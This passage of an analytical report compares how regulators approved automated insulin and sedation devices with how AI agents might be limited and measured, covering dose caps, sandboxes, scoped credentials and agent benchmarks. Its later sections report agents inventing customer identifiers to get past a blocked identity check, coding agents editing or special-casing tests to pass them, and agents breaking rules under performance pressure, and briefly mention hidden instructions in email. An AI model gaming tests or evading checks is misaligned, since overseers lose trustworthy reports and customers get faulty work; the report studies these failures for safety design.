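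### Explanations outside the device

Automated insulin delivery may simply have had more room to improve on existing care than Sedasys did. People with type 1 diabetes were already dosing themselves with a dangerous drug day and night, and in the Control-IQ trial those without automation were outside the target glucose range for about ten hours a day. Sedasys was competing with methods that were already fairly safe, and nobody in either group of its 1,000-patient trial died.

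A dangerous status quo is the strongest of the rival explanations, and it fits the way the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks. It doesn't fit every case, because Et Control won approval even though anaesthetists were already managing gas competently by hand. A dangerous status quo may therefore matter most when no specialist will be nearby. The explanation is also incomplete, because evidence that people do a task badly doesn't show that software does it better. Applying it to AI agents would require measured human error rates on the same task, which nobody has for most office work.

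A second possibility is that people tolerate the risk because the person who bears it also gets the benefit. Someone who wears a pump gets the better nights, suffers the low glucose and can switch the automation off. With Sedasys, patients would have borne the risk while much of the saving went to clinics and insurers. But the FDA has also authorised Control-IQ for two-year-olds, whose parents decide for them, and none of the twelve risks in the agency's controller rule concerns who benefits. The idea may explain public acceptance better than it explains the FDA's decisions. It would count against many uses of agents, such as the online shop's coding agent, whose mistakes would affect customers who never agreed to the risk.

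Patient groups also pressured the FDA. The charity JDRF, now called Breakthrough T1D, wanted the agency to publish guidance on what developers of an artificial pancreas would have to prove. Its petition drew more than 100,000 signatures, clinicians and members of Congress sent letters, and 155 young delegates lobbied their representatives in June 2011. The FDA published a draft that December and the final guidance in November 2012. JDRF reported in *FDA Issues Final Artificial Pancreas Guidance* that the agency had accepted nearly all of its recommendations. Sedasys had no comparable patient movement, and a medical society opposed it.

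The campaign directly affected one of the five features. The 2012 guidance recognised time in range as a possible trial endpoint, although the FDA still had doubts about that measure when it authorised Control-IQ seven years later. Glucose was always measurable, but its acceptance as a measure of success was partly negotiated. But the campaign can't explain everything. The first hybrid system still needed almost four more years and a pivotal trial. A petition to the FDA also does little to explain the European approvals of two other insulin systems, Diabeloop in 2018 and CamAPS FX in 2020, which came under different rules.

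Patients were also already using the home-built open-source systems, which *Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery* (Downey, Quigley and colleagues, 2023) describes as developed outside the usual manufacturing environments. Some patients would have kept using these unapproved systems if the FDA had refused commercial ones, so refusal could no longer keep software out of dosing. These users also showed that automated dosing could work in ordinary homes. It is hard to say how much this influenced the FDA, because home-built systems don't produce the controlled evidence the agency asks for.

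In early 2023, the non-profit Tidepool won FDA clearance for an app based on one of the community's algorithms. This clearance came too late to explain the first approvals. Tidepool used the 510(k) route that Control-IQ had opened, and despite years of unofficial use of the algorithm, the app had to meet the same special controls, including clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Many companies already run AI agents without anyone's approval, and the Tidepool case suggests that a regulator who arrived later could still ask for proper trials.

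### Necessary, helpful or unknown

A narrow action space and continuous feedback look necessary for engineering reasons. Without feedback the software could not detect a wrong dose, and without a narrow action space nobody could list the hazards, as the FDA had to do before it could write special controls. The comparison can't prove that either condition is necessary, because every device in the table is a closed loop with a single job, so neither condition varies.

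Trials of the finished product also look necessary, at least for the FDA, and Sedasys shows that they have to include the right users and the right comparison. A numerical target helps a lot, though Sedasys was eventually approved without one. Advocacy and open-source use look helpful but not necessary, since they probably sped up approval but didn't replace any of the evidence.

Permission to work with no specialist nearby is a separate matter, and it is what most people mean when they talk about autonomous agents. Of these four cases, only insulin has it. Insulin is also the only case in which the user already had authority over the drug, a layperson could correct most errors, and the existing practice was dangerous. Any one of these conditions might have been enough, or the FDA might have needed all three. Four cases are too few to tell, especially since the table alone lists seven conditions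 and the devices differ in many other ways. If the FDA approved a propofol loop for clinics with no anaesthetist on site, prior authority and easy correction would both look much less important.

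## Can an agent's actions be limited the way a dose is limited?

Limiting a system to a narrow range of actions is useful mainly because people can then work out the worst it could do. For an insulin controller, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. The same arithmetic works for an AI agent when its actions come in amounts, such as money spent or messages sent, but most of an agent's actions don't come in amounts.

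### Why a dose has a worst case

An insulin controller chooses one number at a time, the rate at which the pump delivers insulin, between zero and a maximum. In any given situation, a higher rate lowers glucose further, so an engineer can find the worst overdose by checking only the maximum rate and the worst underdose by checking only zero. Doses also add up, so the engineer can learn most of what they need to know about the past from a running total.

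In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA suggests several limits that manufacturers could put on delivery. The simplest are a maximum and a minimum dose. The minimum isn't always zero. For example, a machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air. The FDA also suggests limiting the total delivered over time, including whatever the body has not yet responded to (for insulin, this is called insulin on board). A limit on how fast delivery may change helps stop the controller from swinging between too much and too little.

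The device should also warn its user when it gets close to a limit, for example when it has run at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target. Both the Omnipod 5 and Control-IQ have a maximum-delivery alert, according to the FDA summary republished by Innolitics.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative and describe no real patient or product. Suppose that one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and that the person needs 1 unit an hour of background insulin to keep glucose steady. The controller may give up to 3 units an hour. Glucose is at 150 mg/dL when the sensor starts to read falsely high, and the fault lasts two hours. The controller runs at its maximum the whole time and delivers 6 units to someone who needed 2. The excess is 4 units:

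Largest fall = 50 mg/dL per unit × (3 − 1) units an hour × 2 hours = 200 mg/dL

That would take glucose from 150 to below zero, which is impossible, but the person would be in serious danger well before then. The maximum rate lets us calculate the harm, but it doesn't keep the harm to an acceptable level.

Suppose the system also caps excess insulin on board at 1.5 units. The controller reaches the cap after 45 minutes and has to return to the background rate. Glucose can then fall by at most 1.5 × 50, or 75 mg/dL, from 150 to 75, which is just above the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia.

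A limit on how fast the delivery rate can change would help less in this case. If the controller could raise the rate by only 0.5 units an hour each half-hour, it would run at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 units an hour for half an hour each. The excess would total 2.5 units.

The figure of 75 mg/dL also holds only if none of the excess insulin wears off during the fault. According to *OpenAPS features*, the manual for the open-source system AndroidAPS, the loop stops dosing when insulin on board exceeds the cap and can start again once it drops below. If half a unit wore off in the example and the controller replaced it, the excess would total 2 units and glucose would fall to 50 mg/dL. Because the cap limits only the insulin waiting to act at any moment, a long enough fault can still do serious harm, though more slowly than it would without a cap.

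| Limits in force | Excess insulin | Nominal fall | Glucose after starting at 150 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum rate only | 4 units | 200 mg/dL | Below zero, where the model breaks down |
| Maximum rate, gradual increase | 2.5 units | 125 mg/dL | 25 mg/dL |
| Maximum rate, cap on insulin on board | 1.5 units | 75 mg/dL | 75 mg/dL |
| Same cap, half a unit replaced | 2 units | 100 mg/dL | 50 mg/dL |

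If the sensor instead read falsely low and the pump stopped for two hours, the person would miss 2 units and glucose would rise by a nominal 100 mg/dL, to 250. That is unhealthy but usually less urgent than a severe low.

All of this assumes that glucose responds linearly to insulin, which it doesn't. Huang, Fu and colleagues point out in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) that simplified models can miss much of how glucose behaves. Insulin under the skin acts after a delay, a person's sensitivity to it changes, and meals and exercise also affect glucose. A run during the sensor fault could take glucose well below 75. The model also leaves out the body's defences against low glucose and any sugar the person eats.

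The limits also have to apply before the dose, because a delivered dose can't be taken back. *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* explains that some closed-loop systems carry a second hormone, glucagon, which raises glucose. But glucagon only counteracts the insulin, which stays in the body until it wears off.

### How tight real limits are

The cap in the example would be far too low for many people. AndroidAPS puts a hard limit on the background rate a user can allow, which is 2 units an hour for a child, 10 for an adult and 25 during pregnancy. It recommends a personal maximum of four times the user's highest normal rate. That would be 4 units an hour for the person in the example, so the adult hard limit of 10 would catch only large errors, such as a typing mistake.

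The AndroidAPS manual suggests initially capping insulin on board at an average meal dose plus three times the highest background rate. If the person in the example takes 6 units with a meal, the cap would be 9 units, which could lower glucose by a nominal 450 mg/dL. The cap has to be this high because it counts meal insulin too. A cap of 1.5 units would leave most meals uncovered, so a cap low enough to guarantee safety against every sensor fault would stop the system from doing much of its job.

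Researchers have tried to address this by varying the cap. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints for a Hybrid Artificial Pancreas*, set different caps for fasting and for the hours after a meal. Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, argue that the cap should also adjust as a patient's response to insulin changes. Both approaches make the cap more useful but harder to check, because the worst case depends on whether the software has judged the situation correctly.

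There is some evidence that such caps help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control*, tested a controller on 100 simulated patients with noisy sensors, inaccurate pumps and large meals, and found a high risk of hypoglycaemia. The risk became low after they added an insulin-on-board calculator and made a second change to the controller. With two changes, the result doesn't show how much the calculator contributed.

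Designers can also remove an action entirely. The original OpenAPS algorithm, another open-source design, can't give boluses. This is stricter than capping the size of each bolus, which would still let a faulty controller give one after another.

### A learned controller inside a limit

Huang and colleagues tested an arrangement that resembles a language model surrounded by checks. They used reinforcement learning to train a dosing controller on simulated patients. The controller shows that a narrow action space can still contain very dangerous actions, because it could choose any rate up to 5 units a minute. A single five-minute step could therefore deliver 25 units, a nominal fall of 1,250 mg/dL for the person in the example.

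The safety limiter therefore had to do most of the restricting. It predicted glucose over the next 30 minutes for many possible sequences of doses and rejected any that would take glucose below 54 mg/dL. If none remained, a simple formula adjusted the controller's dose, stopping insulin completely if glucose was already below 54. Simulated adults spent 72.51% of the time in the target glucose range, about 2.5 percentage points more than with the baseline controller, with no increase in severe highs or lows.

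But the limiter uses the same glucose readings as the controller, so a sensor that reads falsely high would cause errors in both. A cap on insulin on board relies on the record of past doses instead, so a sensor fault can't raise the cap. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* describes an outer layer that applies such a cap. When estimated insulin on board gets too close to its limit, the layer changes the controller's glucose target so that the controller suspends insulin.

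The same principle applies to agents. False instructions in an email may mislead both the agent and a checker that reads the email. A spending cap depends only on the amount spent, so nothing in the email can raise it.

### The same limits for an agent

An instruction such as "never touch the customer database" is not a hard limit, because it is only part of the model's input and the model may fail to follow it. The table shows how limits outside the model could work for the coding agent at the online shop.

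| Limit | What enforces it | Example at the shop | Nearest insulin equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list, a list of the only tools the agent may call | The harness, which refuses every other call | The agent may open files and run tests | Controllers may use only cleared sensors and pumps |
| Scoped credentials, which give access to part of a system | The service that receives the request | The agent's key opens the code but not the customer records | Pumps accept commands only from a paired controller |
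| Sandbox, an isolated computing environment | The operating system or a virtual machine | Tests run on a private copy of the site with no internet access | Controllers can affect nothing except the pump |
| Spending cap | The bank or payment provider | The agent may spend $50 a day on computing | A cap on total insulin |
| Deterministic check, ordinary code with fixed rules | A program between the model and the tool | The program rejects any change to payment files | A maximum rate |

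These limits fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. An allow-list works only if the harness applies it correctly. Scoped credentials still work when the harness is misconfigured, because the database rejects any request the credentials don't permit. A sandbox protects everything outside it, but the agent can still damage what is inside.

The spending cap is the closest match to a dose limit, and it needs a counterpart to insulin on board. Suppose the shop lets an agent order up to $1,000 of stock a day, and suppliers charge the account two days later. If the cap counts only completed payments, the agent can order $1,000 of stock again and again before the first charge appears. The cap has to include orders the shop has not yet paid for. With that change, the shop's owner can work out the largest possible bill as easily as an engineer can work out the largest dose.

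### A gateway between an agent and a ventilator

*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a barrier of this kind built for hospital equipment. The gateway connects the Model Context Protocol, a common interface through which agents find and call tools, to a standard that medical devices use to exchange data. An agent can read measurements and alarms from a patient monitor and a ventilator. It can also propose acknowledging an alarm, changing the oxygen concentration, or changing the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths.

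The gateway fixes everything else, including what the agent can see, which proposals it can make and what rules they must meet. In one example, the agent proposes 45% oxygen. The gateway checks that the figure is between 21% and 100%, that the proposal names the right device and that the device's data are recent enough. It then accepts the proposal as a dry run and sends nothing to the ventilator. Even if a person approves the proposal, the gateway only records the approval. It rejects the approval if the device's state has changed since the agent made the proposal.

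Gerlach and Fischer tested the gateway's central promise by trying all twelve of its data resources and seven tool requests. None of them caused a command to be sent to a device. In one test, the gateway accepted the three valid proposals and rejected the four invalid ones. It also behaved as intended in 14 sequences of changing conditions, including missing, outdated and out-of-order data.

Five language models then answered questions about the device data and got 414 of 420 answers right. In three of the six failures, a model wrote that no alarm was active but set the alarm field to "true". A program with no language model got all 28 of its answers right, so these tasks didn't need an AI agent.

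The devices were all simulated. The gateway permits no actions at all, which is the easiest limit to check because nobody has to decide whether one action is worse than another. But an agent that can only make proposals has no delegated authority over the ventilator. If a later version did send the command for 45% oxygen, the range check would show only that the setting was permitted, not that it was right for the patient. Gerlach and Fischer leave clinical suitability outside their safety claim. They also note that a model could still give a misleading summary, and a doctor might act on it.

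### Safe steps and safe tasks

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying safety rules for agents, verifying their plans and enforcing the rules. They found that the most mature method checks each action just before the agent takes it. One such system, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and needed only milliseconds per rule. But such a check can't evaluate steps the agent has not yet chosen.

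The alternative is to check a whole workflow before it starts. The program AgentProof did this for 18 agent workflows and found structural defects in 27% of them. It can check a workflow with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only if a developer has laid out every possible path in advance. It therefore can't check an agent that decides each step after seeing the last result.

In one study in the survey, which tested agents that handle transactions for customers, checks blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Many agents responded to a block by inventing customer identifiers to get past the identity check. An agent can often reach the same goal by another route when one action is blocked, whereas an insulin controller that reaches its cap has no other action available.

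This result needs replication. It comes from a single study of two fairly small open-weight models, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest certainty rating, as they do for seven of the nine main claims they assessed. Agent-C, another system in the survey, did much better. When GPT-5 was about to make a forbidden tool call, Agent-C steered it towards a permitted one. Compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Blocking may therefore work badly mainly when it leaves the agent with no acceptable way to continue.

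Somebody also has to write the rules as code. Software can easily enforce "no more than 3 units an hour", but "don't give refunds to people who aren't entitled to them" is harder to translate. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues discuss, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was valid code 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do much better. Any remaining errors are still dangerous, because a checker with the wrong rule can approve harmful actions without any sign of a fault.

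### Actions that don't add up

The arithmetic for insulin works because doses can be compared by size. An agent at the shop might delete a file, email a customer or change a price, and these actions have no common scale. Developers can sort actions into rough levels, with reading at the bottom and deleting near the top, but these levels don't distinguish deleting a temporary file, which does no harm, from deleting the only copy of the accounts, which could ruin the business. Measuring actions by the money they spend doesn't work either, because emailing the customer list to a stranger costs nothing.

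An engineer who knows that 3 units of a drug an hour is survivable also knows that 2 units an hour won't cause a worse overdose. An agent's commands don't fall on a scale like this, so there is no maximum to test, and a developer who tests one command learns very little about the next.

Permitted actions can also combine into harmful ones. An agent's job may include reading the customer list and sending email, but an agent with both permissions can leak the list. A running total can catch too many small doses, but it can't catch this kind of combination. Checking every sequence isn't practical, because an agent with ten tools can make ten calls in ten billion different sequences, even ignoring what each call contains. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions.

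Rules that account for earlier steps can deal with some combinations of actions. For example, once an agent has opened customer records, the harness could block email to outside addresses for the rest of the task. This works for combinations somebody has thought of. It may fail if one agent reads the records and passes them to a second agent that sends the email. Dantas and colleagues list interactions between agents among the field's open problems.

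Medical treatments can have combined effects too, but working out how two control loops disturb each other is manageable. The rule for insulin controllers also requires the manufacturer to trace every identified hazard to a control and show that the control works in the final device. Nobody could do this for an agent with access to email, a browser and a company's files.

### One tool that contains all the others

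A short allow-list can also be misleading. An agent whose only tool is a shell, a program that runs whatever commands it is given, has just one entry on its allow-list. It can still delete files, install software, contact other computers, write new programs and do anything else that its account on the computer allows.

Less obvious tools can have the same effect. The coding agent at the shop has no shell, but it writes tests and has a tool that runs them. A test is a program, so the agent can use one to do anything the test machine permits. A check based only on the tool's name would not distinguish this from an ordinary test run.

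In such cases, the useful limits are the sandbox and the credentials, because they apply whatever command the agent runs. If the test machine has no internet connection, no customer data and no key to the live website, a harmful test can damage little besides the test machine. This is probably the best way to limit an agent that has a shell, but it only works for jobs the agent can do inside the sandbox. It doesn't cover releasing the repaired discount function to customers, because the code has to leave the sandbox.

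### What can be undone

People can completely reverse many software actions, which gives agents an advantage over insulin pumps. A developer can restore the previous version of a file, and the shop can cancel an order before the supplier ships it. This can partly make up for the lack of a scale for measuring how harmful an action is. The shop might let the agent do anything the shop can undo and require approval for the rest, without ranking every action by harm.

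But some actions are as final as a dose, such as sending a customer list to a stranger. Others are reversible only for a while. If the agent releases a faulty discount function at nine and the shop notices at noon, a developer can restore the old code in a minute, but hundreds of customers may already have paid the wrong price. The shop must then either honour or cancel those orders.

Delaying an irreversible action can leave time to cancel it. The shop's mail system could hold the agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes so that a person or another check can stop them. Insulin acts slowly, which gives people a similar chance to eat something before their glucose falls too far. In both cases, the delay helps only if a person or a monitoring system detects the mistake in time.

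Whatever is used to undo an agent's actions also needs to be protected from the agent. An agent that can delete backups can make a recoverable mistake permanent, so its credentials should not give it access to them.

### A few tools may be enough

Each of these limits makes an agent less general, and people want agents largely because they are general. If the shop removes the browser, the shell, outgoing email and access to the live site, its agent will be safer but able to do much less. The insulin cap similarly limited how well the system could handle meals, but its designers knew exactly which extra task they had to allow for.

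One reply is that many valuable tasks need only a few tools. An agent that matches invoices to orders has to read two sets of records and flag differences. An agent that books appointments needs a calendar and a way to send one kind of message. The model can remain general while each job gets its own small set of permissions that expire when the job ends. The shop could use one model for invoices in the morning and tests in the afternoon without giving it both sets of tools at once.

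This seems right for routine work, and it would bring back much of what makes a dose easy to limit. For the invoice agent, a developer could list nearly every possible action in an afternoon. But somebody has to define each job and write its rules, and Dantas and colleagues warn that writing formal safety rules takes expert effort that doesn't scale easily to many uses.

The reply is weaker for open-ended work. Suppose the shop asks an agent to find out why sales fell last week. The answer might be in the website's code, the advertising account or a competitor's prices, and nobody knows which tools the agent will need until it starts looking. The owner could begin with read-only access and add permissions as the agent asks for them, but then a person has to approve access each time the agent needs another tool.

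## Is anything in an agent's work as measurable as blood glucose?

Limits on an agent's actions cap the damage it can do, but checking whether it is doing the job properly takes measurement. In an insulin system, the controller uses the latest glucose reading to correct the dose while the system is running. After a trial, researchers use the stored readings to work out how well the system did.

The quantity used to adjust a treatment is rarely the one used to judge its result. An anaesthesia controller adjusts the drug according to brain activity, but patients judge the anaesthetic by whether they stayed unconscious and woke up well. Doctors adjust a blood-pressure drug according to cuff readings, but they prescribe it to prevent strokes years later. Most work that companies give to agents is similar. The online shop's coding agent corrects its work by running tests, but the shop's owner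 cares whether customers pay the right price.

### What makes a signal good enough to steer by

New readings have to arrive faster than harm develops. A reading every five minutes is enough for insulin delivered under the skin, which acts slowly, but would be far too infrequent for a sedated patient who has stopped breathing. Software can do harm faster still. An agent with access to the shop's mail system could send thousands of wrong messages in a minute, and a nightly review would find them only after customers had read them.

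The designer also needs to know how late and how wrong the readings can be. In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA warns that a sensor's accuracy can change across its range. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, can become less accurate when oxygen is low, which is when an error matters most. Brain monitors used in anaesthesia can pick up interference from a surgeon's electrical cutting tool, and other drugs can shift their readings. The FDA suggests that some devices may need software that detects a failing sensor and switches to a backup.

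Somebody also has to test how closely the measured quantity follows the one that matters. The FDA's example is a machine that adjusts oxygen for newborn babies. Doctors want to control the oxygen in a baby's arteries, but they may not be able to sample arterial blood continuously, so the machine relies on a pulse oximeter. The manufacturer has to show how well the oximeter reading represents arterial oxygen across the babies the machine will treat.

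Even a good sensor fails sometimes. The FDA's 2012 guidance on artificial pancreas systems lists the errors that a manufacturer should test, and warns that some of them could be life-threatening. One way to test them is to type false readings into the system. The FDA wants the effects checked at both low and high glucose, because the same error can be harmless at one level and dangerous at the other. Each error has a rough equivalent at the online shop:

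| Sensor error | What an insulin controller may do | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely high reading | Give too much insulin | Every test passes although the discount function is wrong, so the agent releases it |
| Falsely low reading | Withhold insulin the person needs | A faulty test rejects correct code, so the agent breaks the code to satisfy the test |
| Wrong trend (rising when glucose is falling, the reverse, or an impossible rate of change) | Add insulin during a fall | A sales report omits recent refunds, so a harmful price change appears to be working |
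| Dropout, for a few minutes or for good | Continue without feedback | A search tool fails and returns an empty list, which the agent treats as "no problems found" |

Developers could test an agent in the same way, by feeding it false results from its tools. Researchers have often done this with hostile text, such as an email containing hidden instructions, but less often with ordinary faults. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. None was designed mainly to test how an error spreads through a plan of many steps.

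### How well glucose measures predict harm

Diabetes control has two main measures. The older one, HbA1c, is the percentage of haemoglobin that has glucose attached to it, and it reflects average glucose over about 90 days. The other, time in range, is the share of time glucose stays within its target band.

The best evidence for HbA1c comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, published in 1993, which compared intensive insulin treatment with the usual care of its day in 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes. Intensive treatment kept HbA1c at about 7%, against about 9% with usual care. It cut the risk of developing eye disease by 76% among people who began with none, and it also reduced kidney and nerve damage. But it made severe hypoglycaemia two to three times as common, which HbA1c could not have shown because it reflects average glucose. Someone who spends half the day at 60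 mg/dL and half at 240 has the same average as someone who stays at 150.

Time in range does better on this point, but it has a shorter record as a predictor of complications. In 2019 Roy Beck and colleagues reanalysed data from the same trial. For every 10 percentage points less time in range, they found a 64% higher risk that eye disease would progress and a 40% higher risk of an early sign of kidney damage. The participants had no continuous sensors, so the researchers estimated time in range from seven finger-prick readings on one day every three months. People with more time in range also tend to have lower HbA1c, which makes it hard to tell how much predictive value time in range adds. This probably helps explain why the FDA still had doubts about the measure when it authorised Control-IQ.

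Neither number is enough alone, as the FDA recognizes. In the 2012 guidance, it accepts that a small rise in HbA1c may be worthwhile for some people if they have fewer lows. It tells manufacturers who use time in range to look also at symptoms and at how far glucose strays above or below the range. It also suggests giving readings between 50 and 60 mg/dL more weight than those between 60 and 70.

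Using the same sensor to control the dose and judge the result can also hide the sensor's errors. Suppose a sensor always reads 25 mg/dL too high. The controller brings the displayed glucose down to 90, and the trial counts this as time in range, but the true value is 65, which is hypoglycaemia. A controller that follows the sensor more closely will produce a better record, and no one could detect the error from the stored readings. The FDA therefore wants researchers in early studies to take frequent blood samples and measure them with a laboratory method. HbA1c provides a further check because a laboratory measures it from blood, without using the sensor.

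An agent needs a similar check from a source it did not use in its work. If the shop's invoice agent takes every figure from the order database, comparing its output with that database shows only whether it copied the figures correctly. Asking a few suppliers what they are owed might show whether the database was right.

### From compilers to complaints

The signals available to agents vary enormously in quality. Here are four of them, from best to worst:

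| Signal | Typical delay | Main source of error | Link to the result that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and tests | Seconds to minutes | Cases that nobody thought to test | Close for small, well-specified changes |
| Reconciled accounts | Days to a month | Matching totals that hide errors that cancel out | Close for whether money went to the right place |
| User ratings | Minutes to days | Few people respond, and they reward answers they like | Loose |
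| Complaints | Weeks to months | Many people never notice or never complain | Direct when they come, but far too late to steer by |

Compilers and tests are about as close as software gets to a glucose reading every five minutes. A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Tests run the code on examples with known answers. An agent can use both hundreds of times a day at almost no cost, and the same code usually gets the same result.

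Reconciliation means comparing two independent records of the same transactions, such as a company's books and its bank statement. The bank's record makes it much harder to miss a payment to the wrong supplier. The weakness is delay, because if the shop reconciles its accounts once a month, an invoice agent could repeat a mistake for weeks before anyone finds it. Reconciling daily is one of the cheaper ways to improve a signal.

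Customer ratings arrive quickly, but a wrong decision can earn a higher rating than a correct one. A customer will probably give a support agent five stars for a refund they weren't entitled to, and may give it one star for correctly refusing. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to raise its ratings would then learn to grant refunds it should refuse.

Complaints are valuable for judging a system because they come from people who experienced the actual result, but they are nearly useless for correcting it. A customer who paid ten per cent too much may notice months later or not at all, and few complaints could mean either good service or customers who never checked.

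Reid and colleagues describe software engineering as "somewhat the exception rather than the rule". A program can check the output, and errors appear quickly, so the agent can correct its work as it goes. The company that trained the model could also use the same automatic checks to reward successful attempts during training. In law, a qualified person has to assess the work. Long-range planning is even harder to assess, because nobody can say what the best plan would have been, and early mistakes affect every later step.

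The exception is also partial. The coding agent's discount function might pass all twelve of its tests and still charge the wrong price to someone who enters two codes. Tests check only what somebody wrote down, and much of what makes software good, such as whether another developer can understand it a year later, is hard to write as a test. Good checks also get harder to build as agents take on larger projects. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

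### Passing the test without doing the work

An insulin controller can improve its glucose readings only by changing the person's glucose. A coding agent fixing a shop's discount function may have several ways to make a failing test pass. It can repair the function, edit or delete the test, or write code that recognises the test's examples and returns the expected answers. Only the repair gives the shop a function that calculates discounts correctly.

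ImpossibleBench, published in October 2025 by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, directly measures how often coding agents put passing the tests ahead of following the instructions. The researchers changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse. The researchers also found that the cheating almost disappeared when they hid the tests from the agents, and this finding is probably more durable.

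Under this remedy, the agent loses its best feedback because it can't run the tests. A developer could instead let the agent run some of the tests while it works and keep the rest for the final check. Diabetes researchers do something similar when they let the controller use the sensor and then judge the result partly by laboratory blood tests.

The same problem arises outside coding. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents commit ethical, legal or safety violations while pursuing a performance target in 40 workplace scenarios. Some versions of the scenarios explicitly demand a result, and others only create pressure to reach it. A panel of language models graded the violations for severity. The share of runs with a serious violation ranged from 12% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67% for Grok 4.20. In the benchmark's original study, some models did worse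 under pressure alone than under explicit instructions, so obeying a bad order doesn't explain all the violations.

Breaking a rule to reach a target isn't quite the same as faking the result, since the agent may really have reached the target. But a manager who checks only the target would miss both. ST-WebAgentBench, another benchmark in Li and colleagues' survey, gives agents 375 web tasks along with policies to follow, such as asking for the user's consent. The average completion rate fell by more than a third when a task counted as complete only if the agent had also followed the policies.

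Insulin trials report harms alongside benefits. A pump that never delivered insulin would never cause hypoglycaemia, so a manufacturer that reported only how often glucose fell too low could make a useless device look safe. Of the 40 benchmarks Li and colleagues catalogued, 24 measure safety alone, and an agent could do well on many of them by refusing to do anything. Only two give more weight to worse harms. On the others, sending an unnecessary notification could count the same as transferring $10,000 to the wrong account.

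### Right once, wrong the next time

A glucose trial collects thousands of readings from each person, so it also shows how steadily a controller performs. Tests of language models often rely on a single attempt at each question. A score of 97% on such a test could mean that the model fails the same 3% of questions every time or a different 3% on each attempt. The difference matters for delegation because a developer can have a person handle known weak spots, but can't do this when the failures change from one attempt to the next.

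*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently AI models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and each of the five got a right answer at least once in every group. But when a model had to be right on every try and every variant, the average for the five fell to 85.8%. One of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower when it had to be right every time than when it had to be right at least once.

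These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so an agent that works with text would be less affected than one that reads screenshots. The questions take one step to answer, and Kelly and colleagues did not test agents, so that other software wouldn't affect the results.

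Long tasks could make inconsistency much worse. Suppose an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of completing a task without an error is then:

20 steps: 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

100 steps: 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If a test catches nine out of ten errors and the agent repairs all of those, the error rate per step drops from 3% to 0.3%. The chance of finishing without an error rises to about 94% for 20 steps and 74% for 100. The model is no better than before, and nearly all the improvement comes from the feedback. An agent with a mediocre success rate and good tests may therefore be safer to leave unsupervised than a stronger agent with no tests.

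The calculation overstates how well the tests work because it treats errors as independent, which real errors aren't. A model that misunderstood the instructions may write the wrong code and then write a test that the code passes. Reid and colleagues add that language models often misstate their own confidence, so an agent's claim that it checked a step can't replace the check.

### One agent, many success rates

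A glucose controller repeats one task, so a single set of trial figures is a good guide to its later performance. An agent's success rate depends on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines this for the company's own coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, the long computations that produce new models, and 25% of assignments to write the code that runs finished models for users.

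These agents all worked for expert users at one company, in the field where agents have the best feedback. Monitoring may go better partly because a training run produces a steady stream of numbers, but code for running models may also be harder to write. The two percentages can't separate these explanations.

Agents also did worse on longer tasks. They completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. At that pace, a success rate is out of date within months. People who check everything when agents succeed 23% of the time may stop checking when the rate reaches 90%, even though one task in ten still goes wrong.

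An agent's average success rate over all tasks would be a poor basis for deciding what it may do. An agent that is right 79% of the time on one kind of work and 25% on another averages 52% if the two are equally common, which is far from its success rate on either. The FDA avoided this problem by authorising Control-IQ for one group of users at a time, on evidence from that group. The same approach for agents would require measuring the success rate on each kind of task, and a company may give its agents hundreds of kinds.

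It is also easy to mistake measures of activity for measures of results. OpenAI found in an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. It cautioned that overall research progress probably wouldn't keep pace with those measures, because research has many other bottlenecks. Lines of code are a little like units of insulin delivered. They show that the system is active, but a higher count can be good or bad.

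### Safety scores that disagree

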